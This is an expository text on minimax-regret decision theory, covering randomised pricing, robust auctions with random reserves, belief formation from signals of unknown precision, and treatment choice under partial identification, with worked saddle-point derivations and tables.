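Guess that both players mix over all the numbers from some lowest price k up to 1, and that the seller's prices have a density g(p). If the valuation is v, the seller collects p whenever the price turns out to be v or less. The expected regret is

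v − [ integral from k to v of p · g(p) dp ]

Nature must be indifferent between all valuations from k to 1, so this expression cannot change with v. As v rises, the first term grows at rate 1 and the integral grows at rate v · g(v). The two rates must be equal:

v · g(v) = 1, which gives g(p) = 1/p

The probabilities must add up to 1, and this fixes the lowest price:

integral from k to 1 of (1/p) dp = ln(1/k) = 1, which gives k = 1/e, or about 0.368

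The chance that the price is p or less is then 1 + ln p. The average price is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and the seller charges more than the best fixed price of 1/2 about 69% of the time. Mahdian, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Additively Competitive Secretaries*, draw the price by picking a number α uniformly between −1 and 0 and charging e^α.

A firm with many customers does not need to draw its price at random. Eren and Maglaras note that one can read the probability of a price as the share of the selling season for which the firm charges it. A firm following the 1/p density in this way could start at a price of 1 and lower it steadily, so that the price is e^(−t) after a fraction t of the season.

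### Nature's valuations

Write S(p) for the chance that the valuation is at least p. A price of p earns p · S(p) on average. The seller's expected regret is the average valuation minus this revenue, and the average valuation does not depend on the price. The seller is therefore indifferent between the prices from 1/e to 1 only if they all earn the same amount c:

p · S(p) = c, which gives S(p) = c/p

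By the guess, nature uses no valuation below 1/e, so S(1/e) is 1 and c is 1/e. Nature's distribution is

S(p) = 1/(ep), for p from 1/e to 1

At p = 1 this chance is still 1/e, so nature puts an atom of probability 1/e on the valuation 1 and spreads the rest over lower valuations. Without the atom, S(p) and the revenue would both fall to zero as p approached 1. The seller would then stop charging prices close to 1, although the seller must charge them to keep nature indifferent.

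The seller's price distribution, by contrast, cannot have an atom. If one price had positive probability, nature could pick a valuation just below it, and expected regret would jump because the seller would lose the sale at that price.

### Checking every deviation

It remains to check that neither player can gain by deviating, including to numbers outside the guessed range.

- If nature picks a valuation v of 1/e or more, the seller's expected revenue is v − 1/e, so the regret is exactly 1/e.
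- If nature picks a valuation below 1/e, the seller never sells, and the regret is v, which is less than 1/e.
- If the seller charges a price from 1/e to 1, the expected revenue is 1/e. The average valuation is the area under S, which is 1/e + 1/e = 2/e, or about 0.74. The regret is therefore 1/e.
- If the seller charges less than 1/e, the buyer always accepts, but the revenue is only p, so the regret is 2/e − p, which is more than 1/e.

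The two distributions therefore form a saddle point, and V is 1/e, or about 0.368. The best fixed price has a maximum regret of 1/2, so randomising reduces the maximum expected regret by 26%. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) gives the same two-sided proof for valuations between 1 and h, where h is at least e and the value of the game is h/e.

This saddle point is unique. Any minimax-regret strategy must keep regret at 1/e for every valuation that nature uses, and only the density 1/p does so. Any worst-case distribution must make all prices from 1/e to 1 earn the same revenue c, so S(p) = c/p on that range. The area under S from 1/e to 1 is then also c, which cancels the revenue and leaves the area from 0 to 1/e as the expected regret. That area reaches 1/e only if S equals 1 throughout that interval, which makes c equal to 1/e.

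The regret at each valuation divides into the part from lost sales, −v · ln v, and the part from charging too little:

| Valuation | Chance of a sale | Regret from lost sales | Regret from low prices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.347 | 0.021 | 0.368 |
| 0.7 | 0.643 | 0.250 | 0.118 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.095 | 0.273 | 0.368 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

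Averaged over nature's distribution, each part contributes exactly half of V.

The first row shows why the seller prices buyers with low valuations out of the market. As Bergemann and Schlag explain, such buyers cannot cause much regret. If the seller never sells to a buyer with a valuation of 0.3, the regret is only 0.3. To serve that buyer, the seller would have to move some probability to prices below 1/e, which would lower the average price. A buyer with a valuation of 1, who accepts every price, would then cause a regret above 1/e.

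### Several buyers

Suppose several buyers arrive one after another and the seller measures regret against the highest valuation among them. Mahdian and colleagues show that the seller can draw one price from the same distribution and offer it to everyone. If the highest valuation is z, the item sells whenever the price is z or less, just as it would to a single buyer with valuation z. The regret is therefore at most 1/e, whatever the order of arrival. No strategy can guarantee less, because nature can set every valuation but one to zero, which leaves the seller with the single-buyer problem.

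The problem is harder in an auction, where bidders compete. In *On the Robustness of Second-Price Auctions in Prior-Independent Mechanism Design*, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2022) let nature pick one distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1, from which each of n bidders independently draws a valuation. The seller can use any selling procedure in which each bidder does best by reporting their true valuation, whatever the others do. With two or more bidders, the expected regret is no longer linear in F, so the duality argument for finite games does not carry over. Anunrojwong and colleagues instead worked backwards from a saddle point that they had not yet shown to exist.

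1. They assumed that there was a saddle point in which the seller holds a second-price auction with a random reserve price. In such an auction, the highest bidder wins if their bid reaches the reserve, and pays the larger of the reserve and the second-highest bid. They also assumed that the reserve has a density between some lowest value r and 1, and that nature has only one best reply. Write Φ(v) for the chance that the reserve is v or less.
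2. The expected regret is linear in Φ. If the seller cannot gain by shifting Φ slightly up or down, the number that multiplies Φ(v) must be zero at every v between r and 1. This gives 1 − F(v) − v · F′(v) = 0, which means that v · [1 − F(v)] is constant. So F(v) = 1 − r/v, with an atom of r at 1, the same shape as with one buyer.
3. The expected regret also depends on F separately at each valuation. Setting its derivative with respect to F(v) to zero, and inserting the F from the previous step, gives an equation for the seller's distribution:

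Φ′(v) + (n − 1) · r · Φ(v) / [v(v − r)] = 1/v

4. Φ must rise from 0 at r to 1 at the highest valuation, and only one r makes this possible. With two bidders it is about 0.203.

With one bidder, the middle term in the equation vanishes and the density is 1/v, as before. These steps don't prove optimality, because they rest on assumptions that might be false. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove it afterwards by checking the candidate pair directly, without using any of those assumptions. They show that no truthful selling procedure has lower expected regret than the auction against F, and that no distribution causes more regret than F against the auction.

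The resulting auction has a clearly lower maximum regret than simpler ones:

| Bidders | Random reserve | Best fixed reserve | No reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.309 | 0.422 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.302 | 0.410 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 0.290 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
| Unlimited | 0.281 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

A fixed reserve lowers the maximum regret by exactly as much as adding one bidder. Where the table's rows increase by one bidder at a time, each number in the fixed-reserve column reappears one row down in the last column. With ten bidders, a fixed reserve has almost no effect, but a random reserve still cuts the maximum regret by a quarter.

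Competition does not drive the regret to zero as the number of bidders n grows, because nature's distribution changes with n. In the limit, only about 0.43 bidders on average have a valuation of 1, and usually at most one has a valuation far from zero, so the second-highest bid does little to raise the price.

The same auction stays optimal if nature can make the valuations positively dependent in either of two standard ways, one of which is to randomise over F before the bidders draw their valuations. If nature can choose any joint distribution, it gives every bidder but one a valuation of zero. The seller then faces the one-buyer problem, which has a value of 1/e.

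Economists also use the method outside auctions and for other criteria. *Uncharted Waters* (2025), on the revenue that a seller of a new product can guarantee, starts from a guessed distribution for one player, works out all of nature's best replies, and constructs one to which the guess is itself a best reply. The right guess varies with the parameters, and for some parameters the proof has to compare a family of candidates. Finding a good guess can therefore be most of the work, even when the final check is short.

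### When the seller knows a lower bound

Return to one buyer, and suppose the seller also knows that the valuation is at least a. If a is 1/e or less, V does not change, because nature was not using valuations below 1/e anyway. For a higher bound, Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2023), in *Robust Auction Design with Support Information*, report the value

V = a · ln(1/a)

The seller's price must still have density 1/p to keep nature indifferent, but between a and 1 this density integrates to only ln(1/a), which is now less than 1. The seller puts the remaining probability on the price a itself. This would have been a mistake in the original problem, where a buyer with a valuation just below a would have refused every price and caused a regret of almost a, but the lower bound on valuations rules out such a buyer.

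With this mixture, the expected revenue from a buyer with valuation v is

a · [1 − ln(1/a)] + (v − a) = v − a · ln(1/a)

so the regret is the same at every valuation. Nature's distribution is S(p) = a/p, with an atom of a at 1.

If a is 1/2, the seller charges exactly 1/2 with probability 0.31, and V is 0.347, whereas the best fixed price has a maximum regret of 0.5. If a is 0.9, the seller charges exactly 0.9 about 89% of the time, and V is 0.095. Always charging 0.9 would have a maximum regret of 0.1, so randomising reduces it only slightly.

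A lower bound a on valuations changes the solution more when there are several bidders, because a reserve price may leave the item unsold, which is costly when every valuation is known to be substantial. With two bidders and an upper bound of 1, the auction with a random reserve is still optimal if a is below about 0.203. If a is above about 0.316, the seller should use what Anunrojwong and colleagues call a pooling auction. It replaces the reserve with a random threshold, and if no bid reaches the threshold, the seller allocates the item to a random bidder. The seller must then charge high bidders less, since otherwise they could gain by bidding low and hoping to win the draw. If a lies between these two values, the seller should randomise over the two kinds of auction.

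### Sellers who want to guarantee revenue

If the valuation can be as low as zero, the payoff game is trivial. Nature picks zero, and every price earns nothing. With a positive lower bound, the payoff criterion tells the seller to charge that bound. Hartline compares this choice with minimax regret and with a third criterion, which maximises the smallest ratio of expected revenue to valuation. For valuations between 1 and 10, Hartline's formulas give:

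| Criterion | Lowest expected revenue | Lowest ratio | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Ratio | 0.30 | 0.30 | 6.97 |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | 3.68 |

The regret-minimising seller never charges less than 10/e, or about 3.68, and so earns nothing from a buyer with a lower valuation. A seller who needs some income in every state would find that hard to accept.

Worst-case revenue becomes a less trivial objective when the seller knows the average valuation. Kos and Messner (2015), in *Selling to the Mean*, let nature choose any distribution between 0 and a known upper bound, here set to 1, with a mean of at least μ. They too conjecture a saddle point and derive its form. Nature again makes all the seller's prices equally profitable, with S(p) = τ/p from a lowest valuation τ up to 1. The seller's price density is proportional to 1/p over the same range. The mean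 determines τ, which is also the revenue that the seller can guarantee:

τ · [1 + ln(1/τ)] = μ

If μ is 3/4, the best fixed price is 1/2, which guarantees an expected revenue of 1/4. Randomising raises the guarantee to about 0.38.

The price density in Kos and Messner's problem has the same shape as in the regret game, but for a different reason. A density proportional to 1/p makes expected revenue rise linearly with the valuation, starting from zero at τ. In the regret game the slope is 1, so the increase in revenue cancels the increase in the benchmark. Kos and Messner's problem has no benchmark, but linearity makes average revenue depend only on the average valuation, so nature gains nothing by changing its distribution while keeping the same mean. The two saddle points coincide exactly when μ is 2/e, the average valuation under nature's distribution in the regret game.

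*Optimal selling mechanisms under moment conditions* (Carrasco, Farinha Luz and colleagues, 2018) extends the idea to a seller who knows the averages of the first N powers of the valuation. The straight line then becomes a polynomial of degree N, adjusted so that the buyer's payment is never negative and never falls as the valuation rises.

Without an upper bound on valuations, Kos and Messner's seller can guarantee nothing, because nature can match the mean by combining a valuation of zero with a tiny chance of an enormous one. For the regret-minimising seller, V is the upper bound divided by e when there is no useful lower bound, so V grows without limit as the upper bound rises.

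## Must both players randomise?

In the pricing game both players randomise, but in many other problems only nature has to. If the decision maker chooses from a continuum of acts and regret is a convex function of the act, they can replace any mixture with the average of the acts in it and do at least as well.

### Why an average act can replace a mixture

A function is convex if the straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, and strictly convex if the line runs above the graph everywhere in between. Jensen's inequality extends this property from two points to any mixture. If ā is the average act under the mixture x, then

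r(ā, s) ≤ sum over a of x(a) · r(a, s), for every state s

Because this holds in each state separately, the largest regret of the average act cannot exceed the largest expected regret of the mixture. If regret is strictly convex, the average act is strictly better in every state, unless the mixture was a single act to begin with. Hodges and Lehmann (1950), in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, drew the conclusion for statistics: when the loss is convex in the estimate, only estimates without randomisation need considering. (Acts with infinitely many dimensions call for some care, because Jensen's inequality can fail there, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) points out.)

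The seller in the pricing game cannot use this shortcut because regret is not convex in the price. Regret falls as the price rises towards the buyer's valuation, then jumps when the sale is lost. Always charging the seller's average price at the saddle point, 0.63, gives a maximum regret of 0.63, compared with 0.37 for the mixture. The ladder decision has no average act, because the ladder cannot be partly thrown away.

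If a person may accept any fraction of Savage's even-money bet, accepting half of it does as well as tossing a coin. Regret is linear in the fraction accepted, so the half bet has a regret of 1/2 whether the bet would win or lose, which equals the coin's expected regret. Someone who cared about the average squared regret would prefer the half bet, because its squared regret is 1/4 and the coin's averages 1/2. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) applies criteria of this kind to a planner who divides a population between a treatment and a control. For a large class of these criteria, the best rules treat only a fraction of the population.

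Nature still has to mix whenever no act is best in every state. Suppose the acts form a closed, bounded and convex set with d dimensions, the states form a compact set, and regret is continuous and convex in the act. Under these conditions, *Games with Continuous, Convex Pay-Off* (Bohnenblust, Karlin and Shapley, 1949) shows that the decision maker has an optimal pure act and nature has a worst-case distribution on at most d + 1 states.

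At the best act, no small move can lower the regret in all of the worst states at once. So if the regrets are smooth and the best act is not on the edge of the set, some weighted average of their slopes in those states is zero. In d dimensions, this average needs at most d + 1 slopes. The weights are nature's probabilities. The expected regret is then a convex function whose slope at the best act is zero, so no other act has lower expected regret.

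Bohnenblust and colleagues also prove that strict convexity makes the decision maker's strategy unique. If two acts were optimal, the act halfway between them would have an expected regret below V against a worst-case distribution, which is impossible.

### A belief formed from one signal

The belief problem from Che and colleagues has this one-sided structure. In the full version, the person sees n independent signals about the yes-or-no question. The signals all have the same unknown reliability π, called the precision, which lies between 1/2 and 1. Nature picks the precision, but not the answer, before the signals arrive.

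A decision rule is a list of beliefs a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, where aₖ is the probability that the person gives to "yes" after k signals for "yes". Someone who knew the precision would apply Bayes' rule and hold the belief q(k, π). The regret is the average squared distance between the two beliefs:

R(a, π) = sum over k of P(k | π) · (q(k, π) − aₖ)²

Later decisions give a reason for using the square. Suppose the person will use the belief to decide whether to take a step that is worthwhile only if the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold c. Someone with belief a instead of q decides wrongly when c lies between the two, and loses the distance from q to c. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average loss is (q − a)²/2. If there were a single known threshold, it would matter only whether the belief was above or below it.

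With one signal, "yes" and "no" signals are equally likely whatever the precision, and the informed beliefs are π and 1 − π. The regret is therefore

½(π − a₁)² + ½(1 − π − a₀)²

Averaging a rule with its mirror image, which swaps "yes" and "no", cannot raise the largest regret. The person can therefore set a₀ = 1 − a₁, and the regret is then (π − a₁)². This is an upward-opening parabola in π, so it is largest at one end of the interval, π = 1/2 or π = 1. The largest regret is the larger of (a₁ − 1/2)² and (1 − a₁)², which is smallest when the two are equal, at a₁ = 3/4. The person's beliefs are then 3/4 after "yes" and 1/4 after "no", with a regret of 1/16 at either end.

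The decision maker's best reply to any distribution over precisions is to set a₁ to the average precision, which leaves an expected regret equal to the variance of the precision. On an interval of length 1/2, the variance is at most 1/16, and only an even split between the two endpoints reaches this maximum. Nature therefore chooses precision 1/2 and precision 1 with equal probability, and V is 1/16.

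Nature cannot play either precision alone at a saddle point, because the person would match it, and nature could then raise the regret from zero to 1/4 by switching to the other.

The person, for their part, would lose by mixing. Suppose they tossed a coin between staying at 1/2 and trusting the signal completely. The average belief is still 3/4, but the variance of the belief is added to the regret:

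(π − 3/4)² + 1/16

The largest expected regret is now 1/8, twice what the belief 3/4 gives.

The 1949 paper contains this solution in different units. Bohnenblust and colleagues let each player pick a number between 0 and 1 and make the payment a strictly convex function of the difference, with its minimum between the extremes. The minimising player picks the one number that makes the payment the same whether nature picks 0 or 1, and nature randomises between 0 and 1. The method also handles unequal penalties. If too much trust in the signal were penalised four times as heavily as too little, the person's belief after "yes" would fall to 2/3, and nature would make the signal perfect with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.

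### Two signals and three

With two signals, a split sample (one "yes" and one "no") says nothing about the answer at any precision, so both the person and the informed observer stay at 1/2. Only matching signals can cause regret. Perfect signals always match and noise matches half the time, so making nature indifferent between the two requires

(1 − a₂)² = ½(a₂ − ½)²

which gives a₂ = 3/2 − 1/√2, or about 0.79, and a value of about 0.043. The person's best reply to probability w on precision 1 is a₂ = (1 + 3w)/(2 + 2w), so w must be √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Pure noise has the remaining probability of 2 − √2, about 0.59. Nature leans towards noise because a matching pair is itself evidence of good signals. Once the person sees one, the probability that the signals are perfect rises from 0.41 to 0.59.

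With three signals, nature no longer uses the perfect signal. If it still mixed only precision 1/2 and precision 1, a two-to-one split could come only from noise, so the person would answer 1/2 after a split and 5/6 after three signals for "yes". Their regret would be 1/36, or about 0.028, at both precisions. But signals with precision 0.9 would then cause a regret of about 0.063, because a split among fairly good signals is informative and the person would ignore it. At the saddle point, nature mixes noise with a precision strictly between 1/2 and 1, and the person's belief is about 0.60 after two signals for "yes" and about 0.86 after three.

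| Signals | Nature's informative precision | Its probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.039 |
| Large n | about 1/2 + 0.80/√n | 0.48 | 0.033 |

### Larger samples

For more than three signals, Che and colleagues have no closed solution. They conjecture that nature keeps to two precisions, noise and some πₙ, with probability w on the second. Three conditions then determine the saddle point:

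1. Best reply: each belief aₖ is what Bayes' rule gives when nature uses this mixture.
2. Indifference: against those beliefs, noise and πₙ cause the same regret.
3. Local optimality: a small change in πₙ does not raise the regret, so the slope of the regret at πₙ is zero.

The first condition can be written out as

aₖ = [w · πₙᵏ(1 − πₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − w)/2ⁿ] / [w · (πₙᵏ(1 − πₙ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − πₙ)ᵏπₙⁿ⁻ᵏ) + 2(1 − w)/2ⁿ]

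and the other two are equations in πₙ and w. The slope condition is new compared with finite games. There nature has a fixed list of states, and one can check each unused state separately. Here the location of the support point is itself unknown.

Any saddle point of the conjectured form meets all three conditions, but a solution to them may not be a saddle point, because the slope can be zero at πₙ even if a precision further away causes more regret. For one and two signals, Che and colleagues prove the saddle point directly. For three, they prove that the equations have a solution, then use the computed beliefs and a root-counting theorem to show that regret falls, rises and falls again as precision increases from 1/2 to 1, so its only peaks are at noise and πₙ. From four to eighteen signals, the results are numerical. As n grows, the informative precision and the value both fall steadily,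 while the probability w moves up and down at first and then tends upwards.

The bound from the 1949 paper allows nature to randomise over more precisions than it seems to use. A rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike has only one free belief for one or two signals, two for three signals and nine for eighteen, so by this bound nature might need as many as ten precisions for eighteen signals.

### Why the regret does not vanish

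As the number of signals grows without limit, the value levels off at about 0.033, a little over half of what it was with one signal. For any fixed precision above 1/2, enough signals reveal the answer, but for any number of signals, nature can pick a precision so close to 1/2 that they are not enough.

Let z be the number of "yes" signals minus the number of "no" signals, divided by √n, and write the precision as 1/2 + c/√n. For large n, z is approximately normal with variance 1 and mean 2c if the answer is "yes" or −2c if it is "no". This distribution doesn't depend on n, so the game reduces to one in which nature chooses c and the person turns z into a belief. A large c would separate the two normal curves enough for z to reveal the answer. If c were always zero, the signals would carry no information, and even the informed observer would stay at 1/2.

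Che and colleagues prove that this limit game has a unique saddle point, in which nature sets c to zero with probability 0.524 and to about 0.799 with probability 0.476. The proof uses the same argument as for three signals. Multiplying the slope of the regret in c by a positive factor gives a strictly concave function, which can cross zero at most twice. Regret therefore peaks at c = 0, falls, and then rises to just one other peak. They also prove that nature's saddle-point strategies in the games with n signals approach this one, so the two-precision pattern for large samples does not depend on the numerical work.

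In practical terms, when the signals are informative, nature keeps the average lead of the right answer at about 1.6 standard deviations, whatever the sample size. With 100 signals that takes a precision of 0.58, and with 10,000 it takes 0.508. The person cannot tell such a lead from luck with any confidence. For 10,000 signals, the limit game gives approximately these beliefs:

| "Yes" signals out of 10,000 | Person's belief | Belief of someone who knows the precision is 0.508 |
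|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5,050 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| 5,100 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 5,150 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |

Someone who knew that the signals were noise would stay at 0.50 in every row. The person's belief lies between these two observers' beliefs and moves towards the informed one's as the lead grows, because a large lead is evidence against noise.

Nature's need for only two points is special to this problem. In the bounded normal mean problem, where the state is a mean between −m and m and the loss is the squared error of the estimate, the decision maker again does not need to randomise. Casella and Strawderman's *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean* (1981) shows that if the interval is about two standard deviations wide or less, nature can place half its probability on each end. The unique minimax rule is then the best reply to that prior, which for one observation X with variance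 1 is the estimate m · tanh(mX). The paper also gives conditions under which three points are enough for somewhat wider intervals.

The number of points keeps growing as the interval widens. Ghosh proved in 1964 that the worst-case prior always has finitely many points, as *A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) recounts. *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that the number grows at least as fast as m · √(ln m). Bickel's smooth cosine-squared density therefore only approximates a prior made up of separate points.

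### When the precision is in fact fixed

The guarantee of 0.033 covers the worst precision for each sample size. In an actual problem, the precision does not drift towards 1/2 as the person collects more signals. Che and colleagues therefore ask how the minimax-regret rule performs when the precision is some fixed π above 1/2. It does learn the answer, but slowly. The mean squared distance between the person's belief and the truth shrinks in proportion to

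e^(−4c*(2π − 1)√n), with c* ≈ 0.799

For an informed observer, who knows the precision, the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−Dn), where D = −ln(2√(π(1 − π))). Quadrupling the number of signals doubles the exponent for the person and quadruples it for the informed observer. The person's regret shrinks at the same slow rate as their error, because by the time the person is nearly sure, the informed observer's doubt is negligible in comparison.

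These rates describe only large samples. At a precision of 0.6, the informed observer's exponent does not overtake the person's until n is close to 1,000, and the rates omit constant factors that still matter at much larger n. For a moderate sample, the beliefs themselves give a better idea of the person's disadvantage. If 60 out of 100 signals favour "yes", the limit formula gives the person a belief of about 0.88, while someone who knew that the precision was 0.6 would have a belief of 0.9997.

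With a single signal of precision 0.6, the person instead reacts too strongly, moving to 0.75 when 0.6 would be right. This can happen in very small samples because ignoring a signal that might be perfect is the worse mistake. In large samples, the danger is mistaking noise for a pattern, and Che and colleagues prove that the probability of reacting too weakly approaches 1 as n grows. They describe this caution as a drawback that comes with robustness. It is a serious drawback for someone with good reason to think that the signals are decent, who would do better to raise the lower limit on π before solving the game. With a limit fixed above 1/2, nature could no longer choose precisions ever closer to 1/2 as the sample grows.

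### Other signals and other measures of regret

The squared distance came from assuming that all decision thresholds are equally likely. Other weightings lead to other measures, all of the form

B(q, a) = G(q) − G(a) − (q − a) · G′(a)

where G is strictly convex and its second derivative G″ at each point is the weight on thresholds there. This is called a Bregman divergence. G(p) = p² gives the squared distance. Heavy weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, where G″(p) = 1/[p(1 − p)], gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises misplaced near-certainty severely.

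The person does not mix at any saddle point under any of these measures, because they have exactly one best reply to each distribution over precisions, and it is a pure rule. The slope of B in a is (a − q) · G″(a), so against any such distribution the expected regret falls until a reaches the average of the informed beliefs and rises from there on. Every saddle-point strategy is a best reply to nature's, so the person's must be pure. Che and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that B is strictly convex in a. Strict convexity is sufficient but not necessary, and it holds in the two examples but not in general. For G(p) = −ln p, the regret is q/a − ln(q/a) − 1, which is convex in a only up to a = 2q.

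Che and colleagues prove a version of the 1/√n result beyond squared distance and yes-or-no signals, for any finite set of possible signals, any prior probability of "yes" and any of these measures. In every equilibrium, the most informative signal source that nature uses has distributions under "yes" and "no" that differ by order 1/√n. If the difference shrank more slowly, the person would learn the answer along with the informed observer, and if it shrank faster, neither would learn anything. In both cases their beliefs would coincide and the regret would vanish. The general theorem leaves open whether two signal sources are always enough for nature and how large the remaining regret is.

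## What happens when data cannot settle which act is best?

In the belief problem, enough signals reveal the answer if their precision is a fixed number above one half. Some decisions cannot be settled this way. A planner deciding on a new medical treatment may have results from a trial on volunteers, who may respond differently from other patients. A larger trial would measure the effect on volunteers more exactly, but not how much other patients differ. Economists call the effect on all patients partially identified, because even unlimited data would only narrow it to an interval. If that interval contains both positive and negative numbers, more data of the same kind cannot show which act is best.

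### A known interval

Let a be the share of patients who get the new treatment, while the rest get the old one. The payoff is the average gain over giving everyone the old treatment, which equals a times the effect. Suppose first that the trial is large enough for sampling noise to be negligible, and that the planner knows only that the effect lies between a negative number L and a positive number H.

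If the effect is positive, the regret comes from the untreated and equals the effect times 1 − a. If it is negative, the regret comes from the treated and equals the size of the effect times a. Either way, regret grows with the distance of the effect from zero, so nature needs only the two ends of the interval. Making nature indifferent between them gives

H(1 − a) = −L · a, so a = H / (H − L)

Manski derived this share in 2007. If the effect lies between −1 and 3, the planner treats 3/4 of the patients and V is 0.75. Nature sets the effect to 3 with probability 1/4 and to −1 with probability 3/4, so the average effect is zero and the planner is also indifferent.

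As with accepting half of Savage's even-money bet, treating 3/4 of the patients does as well as treating all of them with probability 3/4. A planner who can neither divide the patients nor randomise has to choose between treating everyone and treating no one. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, derive the rule for this case, which is to treat everyone if H + L is zero or more. Here that means treating everyone, which raises the largest regret from 0.75 to 1.

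Dividing the patients is always optimal with two treatments and an interval of this kind. But *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Incomplete Data and Many Treatments* (Stoye 2007) shows that with three or more undominated treatments, the minimax-regret rule may give everyone the same one. The ladder inspection is a similar case, because it was a third act and the person chose it with certainty.

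### Adding sampling noise

Now suppose the trial is small. Let m be the average effect among the kind of people who volunteer, which an unlimited trial would reveal. The planner sees an estimate X, normally distributed around m with standard deviation σ. The target effect, which is the effect on all patients, can differ from m by at most k. This example comes from Stoye (2012), *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*.

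*Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* solves a version in which nature has less freedom than usual. The planner fixes a single prior for m, the part that data can reveal, with equal probability on some number μ and on −μ. For each value of m, nature can then choose any distribution for the target effect that keeps the effect within k of m.

In this game, a decision rule matters only through two numbers. Let A be the overall probability of treatment when m is μ, averaged over the estimates that might turn up, and let B be the same probability when m is −μ. If k is larger than μ, so that the sign of the target effect is in doubt, the rule's largest expected regret is

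½ · max{ (k + μ)(1 − A), (k − μ)A } + ½ · max{ (k − μ)(1 − B), (k + μ)B }

Each half is a known-interval problem. The planner would like to solve both with Manski's shares:

A = (k + μ) / 2k and B = (k − μ) / 2k

The planner does not see m, however, and with a noisy estimate it may be impossible to make A and B differ by that much. The gap between them is largest under the threshold rule, which treats everyone if X is positive and no one otherwise. Under this rule, A is Φ(μ/σ) and B is 1 − Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The solution therefore depends on how Φ(μ/σ) compares with Manski's share:

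- If Φ(μ/σ) is at most (k + μ)/2k, the threshold rule is the only optimal rule.
- If Φ(μ/σ) is larger, a rule is optimal exactly when it has Manski's values of A and B. Infinitely many rules do, and many of them randomise.

So the planner relies entirely on the estimate when it is noisy and hedges when it is precise. This is because using the threshold rule with a noisy estimate already leads to enough mistakes about m to keep A at or below Manski's share.

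### The same trial with two noise levels

When μ = 1 and k = 2, an m of 1 means the target effect lies between −1 and 3, as in the known-interval example, and Manski's share is 0.75. If m is −1, the effect lies between −3 and 1, and the share is 0.25.

With σ = 1, Φ(1) is 0.841, which exceeds 0.75. The threshold rule therefore follows the trial too closely. Nature replies with a target effect of −1 when m is 1 and +1 when m is −1, and the expected regret is 0.841. The planner can lower it to 0.75 with a step rule, which treats with probability 0.866 after a positive estimate and 0.134 after a negative one. This gives

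A = 0.841 × 0.866 + 0.159 × 0.134 = 0.75

Two smoother rules do equally well. A linear rule treats no one if X is below −1.73 and everyone if X is above 1.73, and the share treated rises linearly in between. A normal rule treats a share Φ(X/1.09), which is equivalent to comparing X with a threshold drawn at random from a normal distribution.

| Estimate | Step rule | Linear rule | Normal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
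| −2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.03 |
| −0.2 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.97 |

Any average of these rules is also optimal, but no rule with a single fixed threshold is. Although nothing in the problem favours either direction, moving a fixed threshold from zero to 0.33 or −0.33 lowers the largest expected regret from 0.841 to 0.829.

With σ = 2, Φ(1/2) is only 0.691, below 0.75, and the threshold rule is again the unique solution. Regret now comes from noise giving the estimate the wrong sign. Nature maximises that regret by choosing a target effect of 3 when m is 1 and −3 when m is −1, so V is 3 × 0.309, or about 0.93.

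The switch comes at σ = 1.48. As the noise falls from σ = 2 to that level, V falls from 0.93 to 0.75, and then it stays there. Since σ is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, a trial about 1.8 times as large as the one with σ = 2 lowers V as far as any larger trial would.

### Why the estimate stops mattering

Nature's worst-case distribution explains the plateau. With σ = 1, it combines the two known-interval solutions:

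| Trial effect m | Target effect, with probability | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 with 1/4, −1 with 3/4 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 with 3/4, −3 with 1/4 | 0 |

The planner's updated average for the target effect is zero whatever the estimate. Since the payoff is linear, only this average matters to the planner, so every decision rule has the same expected regret of 0.75 against this distribution, including treating no one and treating everyone. A high estimate makes a positive target effect less likely, but it also makes the effect larger if it is positive, and the two changes cancel out in the average.

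Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium, meaning one in which a signal gives the player who sees it no reason to change course. The planner's own indifference condition therefore does not narrow down the rule, so the only constraints come from nature's, as with the ladder. If A were above 0.75, nature would always set the target effect to −1 when m is 1, and if A were below 0.75, nature would always set it to 3. So A must equal 0.75, and the same reasoning fixes B at 0.25. A great many decision rules satisfy these two equations, because a rule assigns a share to every possible estimate.

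With σ = 2, nature's distribution gives the target effect the same sign as m. The estimate is then worth following, the threshold rule is the only best reply, and the optimal rule is unique.

### Replacing the coin with data

A planner who dislikes tossing coins can often get the same result from random variation in the data. Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) proved this for problems with finitely many acts and finitely many possible distributions of the data, where no distribution has atoms (indivisible lumps of probability). In such problems, for every randomised decision rule there is a non-random one that chooses each act with the same probability under each distribution.

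With two acts, the theorem follows from a result of Lyapunov's. A non-random rule is defined by the set of estimates that lead the planner to treat, and each such set produces a pair (A, B). Lyapunov proved that the pairs from all possible sets form a closed, convex region. A randomised rule's pair is an average of these pairs, or a limit of averages, so it also lies in the region, and some non-random rule produces the same pair.

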